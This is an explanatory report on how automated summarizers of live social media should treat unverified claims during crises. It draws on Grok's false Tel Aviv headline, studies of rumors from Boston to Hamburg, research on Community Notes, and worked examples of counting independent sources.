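# How automated summarizers of live social media should treat unverified claims during crises

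## What a live crisis summarizer does with unverified claims

A live crisis summarizer is a program that reads social media posts about an unfolding event, such as an attack, earthquake or flood, and writes a short summary that it revises as more posts arrive. People most want this summary in the first hours, when posts are plentiful but officials have confirmed little. The program therefore has to handle unverified claims, and it tends to repeat them as fact unless its designers have decided how it should treat them.

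On 4 April 2024, X, formerly Twitter, began rolling out a version of its Explore page on which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote a headline and a short summary for each trending topic. One headline that day was "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", but there had been no strike. Mashable reported in *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) that the headline also ran in the sidebar of X's homepage, which hundreds of millions of people see. Twitter had employed human editors to write such summaries, but Musk laid them off after buying the company in 2022.

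News reports differ on what went wrong. Mashable's headline said Grok "made it up", and Gizmodo described Grok as creating fake stories out of users' posts. The body of Mashable's article instead blames earlier posts by X users. Its reporter watched the topic trend and saw a sudden burst of paid "blue check" accounts pasting the same false text beside a video of explosions. France 24's *Musk's X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) also reports that verified users shared the story first and that Grok wrote from what was trending.

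The surviving posts support the second account. *Video claiming to show Iranian attack on Tel Aviv is from Ukraine*, from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, records a caption saying that Iran had begun to attack Tel Aviv "with heavy missiles", the same phrase as in Grok's headline. (It dates the posts to 5 April, a day after Mashable's screenshot; time zones may explain the gap.) The clip showed a Ukrainian strike on Sevastopol, in Crimea, in late March, as Thomas (2024) also established by reverse image search in *No, Iran has not started attacking Tel Aviv*. If this account is right, Grok invented very little; it took a sentence that many accounts were repeating and reported it as news. That is harder to fix than invention, because a model that added nothing to its sources would have made the same mistake.

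### Who runs such systems in late 2026

X has kept the feature and extended it. In May 2024 it opened the summaries to paying subscribers under the name Stories, basing them on users' posts rather than news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's X to Summarize News Events Using Grok AI* (2024). X's developer page *Search News*, current in July 2026, defines a story as "An AI generated news story" and describes how outside programs can fetch stories by keyword. X offers the same stories to large customers through its *News lookup endpoint on the Enterprise API*, so other companies' products can show them too. X also gets heavy use during crises. Its head of product named 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, as the platform's busiest day ever, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

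Many users skip the summaries and ask the chatbot directly. Tens of thousands of people a day ask Grok to check a post, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (DFRLab, 2025) found that Grok's answers about the 2025 war were often inaccurate or contradictory.

Google does a similar job when it uses AI to write headlines for news articles. By early 2026 it was calling this a feature rather than an experiment, according to The Verge's *Google says AI news headlines are feature not experiment*. Someone has usually checked the articles, but that does not make the AI's output safe, as discussed below.

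Summarizers for emergency services include both commercial products and research pipelines. Dataminr, a company that sells alerts drawn from public data to newsrooms and public agencies, introduced AI-written event briefs in 2024 that update as an event develops. The designs that outsiders can inspect in detail are research pipelines. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a recent one, which ran a small open language model over more than 200,000 archived posts about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021 but has not had to handle a live stream.

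### Unverified does not mean false

In this report, a *claim* is one checkable statement about the event, and thousands of posts may repeat the same claim. A *rumor* is a claim in circulation that is still unverified. A rumor is *resolved* once public evidence confirms or debunks it. A *contested claim* is one that some sources assert and others deny. For example, residents post that a bridge has fallen, and the highway agency replies that it is standing.

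Calling a claim "unverified" describes the evidence available at the time, not whether the claim is true. Scholars have long used "rumor" in this neutral way, and Spiro and Starbird (2023), who study online rumors at the University of Washington, argue in *Rumors Have Rules* for returning to it. They found "misinformation" (false content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive) and "disinformation" (content planted to deceive) awkward to apply while events were still unfolding, because each term implies that a verdict has already been reached. Calling a post a rumor lets an analyst start work before then. It also avoids the loss of trust that follows when an authority labels a true claim false. They also think rumors can be the better source when officials have a reason to hide something, as when a company conceals pollution.

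A good deal of accurate crisis news starts out as rumor. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, points out in a review of X's AI headlines that videos of the shooting at a Trump rally in 2024 were circulating on X before news outlets had reported an assassination attempt. The Tel Aviv claim was plausible when it appeared, since Israel had just bombed an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus. Iran did launch missiles and drones at Israel nine days later, and a summarizer that had learned from the first episode to discard such claims would have left out early reports of the real attack.

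### How a claim gains certainty on its way through

A summarizer collects posts, groups them, selects what to report, writes the text and then updates it. Each step can make an unverified claim seem more certain, even though no one has learned anything new about it.

When collecting posts, the summarizer needs some signal that an event is worth covering, and the easiest one on a social network is volume. Volume measures interest, though, and users can have a financial reason to stir up interest with false claims. X pays users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract, an incentive that critics told RTÉ had encouraged fake war footage in March 2026. A dramatic false claim is therefore likely to appear in many posts and be picked up as a trend. Musk has said that Grok sometimes reads "tens of thousands of X posts" for one summary, as The Decoder reported in *X's latest AI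 news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos*. If most of those posts copy one caption, reading them all adds little evidence that the caption is true.

**Grouping.** Next the program groups related posts. X attaches a cluster of posts to each story, and its published sample, about a falling share price, lists ten. Douglas and colleagues first sort posts into six kinds of information, among them affected people, damaged infrastructure and official response. Posts on the same topic can take different positions on a claim. A post asserting that missiles have hit Tel Aviv, a post asking whether they have and a post denying it all share a topic, so the posts that question or deny the claim make the story look bigger. Counting copies separately causes a related error. Fifty accounts that paste the same caption are one source, and support for a claim grows only with *independent* sources, meaning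 sources that learned of the matter without relying on one already counted.

When selecting posts, most research pipelines filter only for relevance. Douglas and colleagues reviewed earlier systems and observed that the software treats every post in a category as equally plausible, so an official's verified observation and an anonymous exaggeration enter the report on equal terms. They add a step in which a model receives each post's text, place and time, along with an independent US Geological Survey estimate of the earthquake's local severity. The model rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The program can then write separate reports from high-scoring and low-scoring posts. This only partly solves the problem, because the model judges a post plausible if it fits the expected damage, and a false report of a collapsed school in a badly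 shaken town fits well. The evaluation measured whether the scores varied and whether the reports changed as a result, but not whether posts with higher scores were more likely to be true.

A claim can lose any remaining doubt when the summarizer writes it up. Headlines are short, and qualifying words are the easiest to cut. One post in the EBU's file on the Tel Aviv video carried the words "Unverified Source" and "Is This Real?", but Grok's headline mentioned the missiles without the question. AllSides found the same problem in a July 2024 story whose summary described reports of a medical emergency involving President Biden as "unconfirmed", while its headline stated the emergency as fact.

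Language models also misread tone. When basketball fans complained that Klay Thompson was throwing "bricks", slang for missed shots, Grok reported a vandalism spree, according to Social Media Today. Better sources alone would not prevent such errors. Google's tool produced the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" and linked it to a PCMag article explaining that the ban stood.

X puts the same disclaimer, "Grok can make mistakes, verify its outputs," under every story, whether the story rests on a company's published accounts or on one pasted caption. The disclaimer therefore doesn't help readers tell which claims to doubt. The data format has no obvious place for a more specific warning. Its fields include headline, hook, summary, category, keywords, related posts and time of last update, among others, but there are none for confidence, for who disputes the claim or for corrections.

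**Updating.** Musk promised that summaries would change as information came in, and they do. On 23 July 2024, X ran a headline falsely reporting that Jimmy Carter had died. AllSides reports that the headline changed after roughly an hour, with no note that the earlier one had been false. Someone who saw only the first version would not learn of the error from the updated headline. Outside programs can search X's stories from the past 30 days, and customers keep any copies they make even if X changes or deletes the original. People can also post screenshots and quotations of the false version, which the summarizer may then collect as new posts on the topic.

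### What a designer can do, and for whom

A summarizer can treat an unverified claim in four basic ways. *Withholding* leaves the claim out of the summary unless someone confirms it. *Waiting* holds it back for a fixed time or until specified evidence arrives. *Hedging* reports it in words or numbers that mark it as uncertain. *Provenance display* shows readers who made the claim, when and on what basis, and who disputes it. A system can combine these treatments, for instance by waiting ten minutes and then hedging.

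How a summarizer should treat a claim depends partly on who is reading. Emergency responders read to decide where to send people, and they can check a report by telephoning, dispatching a crew or looking at a camera. To them, a weak report of voices under rubble is a lead. Douglas and colleagues worry that a strict filter would discard this kind of signal because it doesn't match the expected pattern. They want responders to see it, along with its uncertainty, so that somebody can follow it up.

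Most members of the public cannot check what they read. Many will see only a headline in a sidebar, and some will act on it by fleeing, driving toward relatives or passing it on. The same weak report about the rubble may bring a crowd onto a road that ambulances need. There is no reason to expect one text to serve both groups, and a company that sells its summaries to others, as X does, cannot be sure which group will read them.

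Both groups need the summary to be true and calibrated, and they need it in time to act. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true, so about 70 in 100 of the claims it calls 70 percent likely should hold up. The people named in posts, who may not read the summary, need it not to harm them.

These demands conflict, as a school shooting in Bend, Oregon, shows. On 15 October 2026 a gunman killed three children and a teacher there. The same day a post on X claimed that police had confirmed the shooter's identity, gave a full name and asked readers to spread it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) established that police had not confirmed the shooter's identity; their chief had said only that the suspect was a 16-year-old from Bend. The Washington Post identified a different person on 16 October, and a county spokesperson confirmed the suspect's name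 at a press conference that day.

A summarizer built for speed would have published the name on the first evening. One that hedged might have written that, according to posts on X, police had named a suspect. That would have described the posts accurately but still tied an uninvolved person to the killing of children. Calibrated probabilities would not have helped either. If a system publishes ten such names over a year, each marked "10 percent likely", and one proves right, it is perfectly calibrated but has exposed nine innocent people to possible harm from strangers.

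Waiting a day for the attacker's name would have done the public little harm, since a bystander had shot him dead soon after he entered the building. But a parent on the way to the school needed the first posts about gunfire there within minutes, before anyone could have confirmed them.

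## How crisis rumors start, spread and are settled

People in that parent's position ask one another what is going on, repeat what they have heard and guess at the rest without waiting for an official account. Social scientists call this collective sensemaking. Arif, Shanahan and colleagues, in *How Information Snowballs*, list the conditions in which earlier researchers saw it produce rumors: high uncertainty, high anxiety and little official news. The first hours of a disaster meet all three conditions. Starbird (2016) notes that passing on a rumor can relieve anxiety as well as help people understand events.

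*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) quotes a formula from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, psychologists who studied wartime rumors in the 1940s. They held that the amount of rumor about a subject varies with how much it matters to people multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is, so reducing either to zero would end the rumor. An attack will always matter to the people living near it, so in practice only better evidence can end rumors about it.

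Crisis rumors often start from something true. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues traced one rumor from the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, which killed three people. At about 6:30 that evening, NBC News reported that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user mourned an eight-year-old girl who had supposedly died while running the race. Within minutes, another user added a photograph of a girl in a race, and the rumor spread quickly. The child who died was a boy who had been watching the race. Software that checked this rumor against the news would have found a partial match, because an eight-year-old had died.

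In December 2014, while a gunman was holding 18 people hostage in a Sydney café, about twenty police officers took a pre-arranged tour of a mosque in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. A rumor spread that police were raiding homes there.

### What became of 330 rumor threads

Zubiaga and colleagues followed rumors through nine news events in 2014 and 2015. Five were breaking news: the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown; the shooting at Canada's parliament; the Sydney siege; the attack on the French newspaper Charlie Hebdo; and the Germanwings crash in the Alps. The other four each involved a single rumor, such as talk of illness or a coup when Vladimir Putin was not seen in public for ten days.

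Journalists on the team read the most retweeted posts and picked out the ones that carried rumors. They grouped these into stories and marked the post that settled each story, if there was one. Paid crowd workers then labeled a random sample of 330 threads, each made up of a rumor post and its replies. For each of the 4,842 posts, they recorded whether the writer supported or denied the rumor, how certain the writer sounded and what evidence the post offered.

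Of the 330 threads, 159 carried rumors that proved true, 68 carried false ones and 103 remained unverified. Seven in ten of the settled rumors were true. The threads cover only 140 stories, so a popular rumor counts several times.

True rumors were settled much sooner than false ones, with a median of about 2 hours compared with more than 14. A summarizer that waited two hours would therefore see about half of the true rumors settled and a smaller share of the false ones. Zubiaga and colleagues think this is because disproving a statement is harder than proving one. One good witness can confirm that a bridge has fallen, but ruling out a second gunman requires someone who can account for the whole building.

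These medians are based on only 129 of the 227 threads with a known outcome, because the journalists found no post that settled the rumor in the others. Those 129 threads came from about 40 stories. For the rest, the answer may have come outside Twitter or after the team stopped collecting data. Late answers are the most likely to be missing, so the real delays were probably longer.

Rumors spread much faster than they are confirmed or debunked. A post about an unverified rumor drew a burst of retweets in its first minutes, which faded in less than 20 minutes. Posts supporting a still-unverified rumor drew the most retweets and denials drew the fewest, whether or not the rumor was true. A summarizer triggered by a jump in volume will therefore tend to start writing when a claim is spreading fastest and people know least about it.

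The replies are not much help at that stage, because the people replying mostly could not tell true rumors from false ones. Users tended to support both kinds while they were unverified, the true ones slightly more. How much more is unclear, because the paper defines a support ratio that cannot fall below zero, yet one of the medians it reports for that ratio is negative. A simple count is clearer, and it shows that denials outnumbered support only for false rumors, and only after someone had debunked them.

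While rumors were unverified, writers sounded about as certain of the false ones as of the true ones. They also supplied about as much evidence. In the median false rumor, 89 percent of posts included support such as a link, a picture or a quoted source, compared with 85 percent in the median true one. Scoring posts higher for carrying a link would therefore not have helped a program tell these true and false rumors apart.

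Zubiaga and colleagues concluded that well-sourced posts by news organizations often turned out to be unverified reports that gave rise to false rumors. They attribute this to the pressure to publish, which makes quoting a source the minimum standard even if nobody has checked the source. The researchers ranked accounts by their ratio of followers to accounts followed, and 38 of the top 42 belonged to news organizations. High-ranking accounts were more likely to support a rumor whether or not it was true, to write with certainty and to cite an outside source. Low-ranking accounts were more likely to deny rumors. Preferring large, professional accounts is still sensible, but it offers less protection against false rumors in the first hour than later.

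### Boston and the limits of self-correction

To find out how well a crowd corrects itself, Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million posts on the Boston bombing over six days. They chose three rumors that later proved false and coded each distinct post as spreading the rumor, correcting it or doing neither. Posts spreading the story of the girl outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1. The ratio was 18 to 1 for the claim that the US government carried out the attack through Navy SEALs or private security contractors, and 5 to 1 for the accusation against Sunil Tripathi, a student who had gone missing a month earlier.

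The corrections were late as well as few. Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, recoded the same posts in finer categories. False posts about the girl peaked at 2,266 in ten minutes, and corrections peaked less than an hour later, at 56. The false story then continued at a low level after people had stopped correcting it. The government rumor came back even after police had caught the bombers. Its critics mostly told each other how foolish the speculation was and rarely addressed the people who believed it.

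Summarizers will encounter other rumors that develop like the one about Tripathi. He was a 22-year-old student at Brown University, and his family had been using social media to search for him. Shortly after 5 pm on 18 April, the FBI published blurred photographs of two suspects. By 7:40, a few Twitter users, including a former classmate, had remarked that Tripathi looked like one of the men. For the next six hours, people posted about the possible match about one to three times a minute. Most of the posts were openly speculative, and many linked to a discussion on Reddit.

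At 2:43 am one user wrote that Boston police had identified two suspects, and named Tripathi as one. At 2:50 another attributed the names to the police scanner, the radio traffic that the public can listen to. Maddock and colleagues report that Tripathi was never named as a suspect on the scanner. But the claim now appeared to have a source, and the number of false posts per ten minutes jumped from 40 to 4,690. Some established news outlets passed it on. Posts also became less tentative at the same moment. Of the first 725 posts, 520 were speculation, while in the full set flat assertions outnumbered speculative and hedged posts together by about five to one.

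By 5:21 am, corrections nearly matched the false posts in number, as people quoted an NBC statement that Tripathi was not a suspect. Corrections outnumbered the false posts at 6:48, minutes after the FBI had named the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Within a few hours, people had almost stopped repeating the accusation. Tripathi, whose body was found on 23 April, had died weeks before the bombing.

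For about four hours, a program that reported the majority view of the stream would have called an innocent man a terrorist, and it could have cited the police as its source. After the Bend shooting in 2026, a user likewise attributed a false name to police who had never given it. Counting posts would not have caught either error; someone had to ask where the police had given the name.

### Why Chile looked different

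An earlier study was more encouraging. In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete compared seven true stories with seven false rumors from the days after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake and tsunami in Chile on 27 February 2010. For the true stories, 1,123 posts affirmed the claims and 4 denied them. For the false rumors, 502 posts affirmed the claims, 836 denied them and 216 asked questions. Later researchers describe the ratio of affirmations to denials for the false rumors as roughly one to one, and several of them hoped that software could spot false rumors by looking for posts that challenged them.

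The ratio of false posts to corrections was 1 to 1 in Chile and 44 to 1 in Boston, but much of that gap comes from how the posts were counted. Castillo and colleagues dropped identical retweets and counted only distinct posts, while the Boston ratios include every retweet. Including retweets raises the ratio when people retweet falsehoods more than corrections. In the story of the girl, retweets made up 97.6 percent of the false posts and 48.2 percent of the corrections. Without retweets, the 44 to 1 ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

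A single rumor, of a tsunami warning in the port of Valparaíso, accounts for 605 of the 836 denials in the Chilean data. Without it, affirmations of the false rumors outnumber denials by about 2 to 1, close to the ratio for the rumor about the girl in Boston.

But excluding retweets lowers the ratio for Tripathi only to about 3 to 1, and the ratio for the government rumor stays above 10 to 1. Hundreds of posts about the government rumor had identical text but were not retweets, probably because readers had pressed a share button on the InfoWars website. A summarizer that discards retweets and counts the remaining posts would have treated these as hundreds of separate voices.

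Rumors within one disaster also differ a lot from each other. A false report of looting in parts of Santiago drew 218 affirmations and only 2 denials, so a program that relied on denials to detect false claims would have missed it. The Chilean data support a weaker rule, that many denials are a reason to doubt a claim but their absence is no reason to believe it. Even many denials need careful interpretation, because Zubiaga and colleagues found that denials increased after rumors were confirmed as well as after they were debunked, as believers moved on and skeptics kept posting.

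### Who ends a rumor

The Lakemba rumor shows how much a single account can do to spread or correct a claim. At 11:48 am Sky News Australia, with 146,022 followers, posted that police were raiding several homes in the suburb. Arif and colleagues count 137 copies of that post. At 12:50 pm the Australian Federal Police posted that the reports were incorrect. Its media account had only 2,569 followers, but the denial was copied 480 times, and within a minute the rate of denials rose from 3 a minute to 62.

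Arif and colleagues use the term "snowball" for a post that starts with a small audience but travels far because others pick it up. A post can also start with a large audience and spread little. When a user with 105,106 followers repeated the police denial at 1:01 pm, other users copied the post only six times. Follower counts are therefore a poor guide to which post will change the course of a rumor, and a summarizer that ranks posts by the author's follower count could easily have put the police below Sky News.

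The same research group also studied a hijacking rumor. In January 2015, flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet flight to Mexico, and more than 27,000 posts followed. According to the University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016), WestJet was nearly sure that the signal was an error but could not speak to the crew during the final descent. It denied the hijacking anyway and confirmed the denial five minutes later, and the talk dropped off rapidly. The denial that curbed the rumor was therefore unverified when WestJet issued it, though the company was far better placed to know the truth than anyone posting.

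Government accounts were similarly prominent in countering a false rumor during the 2017 hurricanes. Hunt, Wang and Zhuang (2020), in *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing through Twitter*, studied the rumor that emergency shelters would check people's immigration status, which could have kept undocumented families away. During Hurricane Harvey, nine government accounts drew 91 percent of the retweets of denials posted by verified accounts. During Hurricane Irma, five drew 88 percent. News organizations got most of the rest.

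The rumor lasted 18 days in the first storm and just under 6 in the second, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that denials of the first rumor shortened the second. That may be so, but the comparison is weak because the two rumors overlapped by almost five days and had different triggers in different states. The false rumor in Florida began with an accurate statement by a county sheriff, who announced that officers would check IDs at shelters to keep out sex offenders and arrest people with warrants. Many readers took it as a threat to immigrants.

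*Caution* (Jung, Ross and Stieglitz, 2020) examines five false rumors from the violent protests around the July 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg. Its counts include retweets.

| False rumor | Posts spreading it | Posts denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Police planned to use nuclear weapons on protesters (satire) | 2,335 | 41 |
| Police were using army tanks | 840 | 584 |
| A firecracker had permanently blinded an officer | 279 | 513 |
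| Police had raided the Rote Flora, a left-wing venue | 181 | 247 |
| Protesters had attacked a hospital | 54 | 488 |

Denials prevailed for three of the five rumors. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to how early and firmly someone contradicted each rumor, and to who was able to. Anyone standing outside the hospital or the Rote Flora could see that nothing was happening, and left-wing groups quickly said so. Checking the tank rumor meant asking the army, which few users could do, and that rumor had the largest share of posts expressing doubt. A summarizer can therefore consider whether people nearby would be able to see that a claim was false. An hour without any contradiction from the scene is some evidence for a claim they could check, but very little for one that only the army could.

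However, the sample makes the debunkers look better than they were, because Jung and colleagues chose rumors that the police or a public broadcaster's fact-checkers had debunked while the summit was still going on. This excluded rumors that nobody denied.

The nuclear weapons story, which came from the satirical site Der Postillon, poses a different problem. Almost nobody denied it because nearly all readers saw that it was a joke, so a program that measures agreement would have rated it the best supported of the five.

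Institutions also helped spread rumors in Hamburg. The police account, which posted the most effective denials, had itself published a post that helped spread one of them. The newspaper BILD first reported the firecracker story as fact and later removed the claim from its article without telling readers. People who had shared the link were then vouching for an article that no longer supported what they believed. Individual users, meanwhile, deleted many of their mistaken posts, including 37 percent of those spreading the hospital rumor. A summary based on those posts would have remained after they were deleted.

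Official denials probably deserve less credit for stopping rumors than the graphs suggest. Posts about a rumor fall off quickly even if nobody intervenes, so a drop after a denial is to be expected. In Lakemba, posts denying the rumor had already overtaken those affirming it at around 12:35 pm, 15 minutes before the police spoke. But affirmations never returned in any number after the police statement, and the Tripathi accusation also collapsed within hours of an official announcement, so official denials likely do have some effect.

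Post counts measure how much people discuss a rumor, and people can go on believing it after they stop discussing it. Zubiaga and colleagues describe an experiment by Allport and Postman on the attack on Pearl Harbor. Before President Roosevelt's address on the losses, 69 percent of a group of students thought the losses were worse than officials had admitted. A few days later, after the address, 46 percent of a comparable group thought so.

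An official statement can also settle a rumor incorrectly, or fail to come. After the Chilean earthquake, Twitter users reported a tsunami in the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, but the authorities at first ignored it. The tsunami was among the most devastating parts of the disaster. A summarizer that accepted only official confirmation would have left out these reports while people could still have used them.

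### How far the samples reach

All of these studies looked at rumors that had already become popular. For four of the largest events, Zubiaga and colleagues considered only posts that met a retweet threshold, which was as high as a hundred. Castillo and colleagues required close to a thousand posts per story. A single message from someone trapped in a building would not have qualified, though such messages may be the ones that matter to emergency responders. These studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often a claim with three retweets turns out to be true.

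Hindsight also affected the samples. The journalists in the nine-event study labeled posts after a consensus about the facts had formed, so they knew which reports had held up when they classed 4,812 of 7,507 posts as something other than rumor. Some of those reports may have looked as doubtful as the rumors when they first appeared. If so, the seven-in-ten figure understates how often early claims prove true. The choice of events could have the opposite effect, since three of the four single rumors the team tracked were about celebrities or Putin's health. It would be a mistake for a system to use the figure as the starting probability that a claim is true.

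The Boston data are also incomplete. Collection began more than two and a half hours after the explosions and Twitter capped it at 50 posts a second, so most of the initial burst of posts is missing. A complete record would probably still show that falsehoods outnumbered corrections, but the exact ratios might differ.

### From Twitter to X

The posts in these studies date from 2010 to 2017, and the platform has changed since. When Hunt and colleagues found that people preferred to retweet verified accounts, the badge meant that Twitter had judged an account to be of public interest. Users can now buy one, as accounts that spread the false Tel Aviv story did. A program that learned from the older data to trust the badge would be trusting accounts because they had paid for a subscription. X also pays users for attention, which gives them a reason to add to the early burst that Zubiaga and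 colleagues saw arise without payment.

AI-written posts threaten some of the old warning signs more directly. Maddock and colleagues found that false posts about the girl in Boston tended to repeat the same words. A hundred distinct ones used about 260 different words in total, compared with 414 in a hundred corrections. People spreading the story mostly copied it, while those correcting it mostly used their own words. Anyone with a language model can now word one falsehood a thousand different ways at almost no cost. That would erase the difference in vocabulary and defeat the removal of duplicates, which did much to reconcile the findings from Boston and Chile. The older samples cannot show how often this happens during real disasters.

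The main novelty in correcting rumors is Community Notes, a program in which X users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if enough raters find it helpful. Notes seem to work once they appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program's first four years, cites research in which reposts of a post fell by nearly half after it received a note, and replies and quotations fell by more than 30 percent, though the effect depended strongly on timing.

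The weak point of these notes is timing. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. But 87.9 percent of notes never gathered enough ratings for a verdict. Similarly, in the four-year review, 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never had one rated helpful. Health claims circulate for months, and contributors may well move faster during an attack, but the delay would have to shrink from most of a day to a few minutes for notes to appear during the first burst.

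Automation can remove only part of the delay. *Better with Experience* (2026), which proposes AI agents that draft health notes from evidence, concludes that writing notes faster does not shorten the wait for their ratings. Politics may slow the ratings further. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites earlier evidence that contributors tend to rate notes by their political opponents as unhelpful, and much of what people dispute during a war or a terrorist attack is political. A summarizer should read a note when there is one, but it should not treat a post without a note as having passed a check.

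Ordinary replies come sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) used language models to sort 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts that Community Notes contributors had marked as misleading. On 99.4 percent of the posts, someone had left a fact-checking comment before the first note existed, and on average about 70 such comments had been posted by then. Similarly, in Boston, the first objections to the Tripathi story appeared while it was still spreading. A summarizer could read such objections as soon as they were posted.

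It is less clear how far to trust these objections. Every post in that count had attracted a note, so the sample leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, like the looting in Santiago. Seventy objections may also be few under a post with thousands of replies. People dispute true reports too, so before a designer uses objections as an alarm, someone has to measure how often they appear under posts that turn out to be right.

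## Working out how well a claim is supported

A summarizer must estimate how likely a claim is to be true before choosing how to treat it. This estimate, based on the evidence the system currently has, is the claim's *support level*. To set it, the system extracts claims from posts, merges different wordings of the same claim, traces copies back to their origin, counts the independent sources and compares the claim with data from outside social media. It repeats these steps as posts arrive. Tracing and counting are the hardest steps because the number of people a platform shows repeating a claim doesn't reveal how many of them knew anything about it.

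### From posts to claims

A whole post is too large a unit to judge because it can mix true and false claims. A post might correctly say that hurricane survivors could get $750 from the US disaster agency, but falsely add that they would have to pay it back. Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *Beyond Truth Discovery* to list the false claims in Reddit posts that earlier work had labeled false. The model found 914 false claims in 521 posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in 2024, and 557 in 390 posts about the 2025 wildfires around Los Angeles.

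The program gathers a post's text, pictures and linked pages, a transcript of any audio and ten still frames from any video. The model lists the post's claims, searches the web for evidence on each one and keeps those it judges false. It then reviews the evidence again and drops any claim for which it is too thin. A live summarizer could copy the listing step almost unchanged. The judging step would work less well, because the program searched the web long after both disasters, when officials and fact-checkers had already published answers. In the first hour of a crisis, the same search might find little except other people repeating the claim.

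A program can check a claim only if the claim specifies a place and a time. For example, "the bridge is down" should be rewritten as "the Mill Road bridge had collapsed by 6:04 pm". Without the time, the system may flag a false conflict, since "the gunman is at large" can be true at three o'clock and false at four. The claim that a photograph or video shows a particular event can be false even when the event is real, so the system should keep separate records for the event and for the photograph or video.

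Next the summarizer has to recognize that "bridge gone", "the river took the bridge" and a sentence in Spanish all express one claim. Language models are good at this, but they can merge too many statements or too few. If the system merges "damaged" with "collapsed", every sighting of a crack becomes evidence of a collapse. If it merges too little, one well-supported claim looks like several weak ones. A sensible rule is to merge two statements only when neither could be true without the other. A report of a collapse then still counts as evidence of damage, but not vice versa.

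### Five thousand posts, two origins

Suppose an earthquake hits a town, and within half an hour 5,000 posts claim that a road bridge has collapsed. At 6:04 pm a driver posts a photograph of the broken span. At 6:09 a resident writes that she watched from her window as it fell. Everyone else who posts the claim gets the news, directly or indirectly, from one of these two people.

| Type of post | Posts | Traced to the driver | Traced to the resident |
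|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand reports | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reposts made with the platform's button | 3,700 | 3,050 | 650 |
| Pasted or reworded copies | 900 | 750 | 150 |
| Links to a local radio station's story | 398 | 398 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,199 | 801 |

The platform records where the 3,700 reposts came from, but finding the pasted and reworded copies requires comparing texts and images. The radio story is the easiest to misread because it looks like professional confirmation, and only someone who opens it will learn that the station relied on the driver's photograph.

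Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the count into a support level. It starts from the odds that the claim is true before anyone has read a post. Each independent source then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the source would be to make this report if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after = odds before × ratio for source 1 × ratio for source 2

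If shaking this strong brings down one such bridge in ten, the odds that the bridge has fallen start at 1 to 9. If a first-hand report like these is six times as likely when the bridge has fallen as when it hasn't, the driver's report raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. The resident's report then raises them to 36 to 9, or 80 percent. The other 4,998 posts should barely change the probability, since people repeat true and false rumors about equally readily at this stage.

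Suppose the system treats all 5,000 posts as independent but gives each one almost no weight, a ratio of only 1.01. Multiplying 1.01 by itself 5,000 times gives about 4 × 10²¹, so the system would be practically certain of a collapse that it should put at 80 percent. Reducing the weight further does not fix the method, because the system would then ignore a claim that has two good witnesses and few reposts, which is often how a true report looks in its first minutes.

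The result also depends heavily on whether the claim has two origins or one. If the resident only heard a crash and inferred the collapse from the driver's photograph, she is not a second witness to it, and the figure drops back toward 40 percent.

Database researchers worked on the same problem well before language models were available to help. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give an example in which three sources independently list the employers of five people. A majority vote gets four of the five right and ties on the fifth. Two more sources then copy the least accurate list, and one of them adds an error. A vote among all five sources gets three of the five people wrong.

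One way to detect copying between sources is to look for shared mistakes. Independent sources often report the same true facts, but they rarely invent the same false detail, so a shared mistake suggests copying.

Two sources that give the same false name might each have heard a rumor, but if they also give that person the same invented job, they almost certainly drew on the same text. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al Ahmed wrestled a gun from one of them, but within hours many posts credited an "Edward Crabtree" instead. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traced the name to an article on The Daily, a site registered on the day of the attack. The article described Crabtree as a 43-year-old IT professional. When Grok repeated the name, it called him a "43-year-old Sydney IT professional",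 according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

Splitting the article into claims and checking each one would have exposed it sooner. The article said the attack began at 2:47 pm on Saturday, while police said 6:40 pm on Sunday. It also said Crabtree pinned the gunman down, but video showed the gunman walking away while Ahmed pointed the weapon at him. A system that found these two errors would have had good reason to distrust the name Crabtree.

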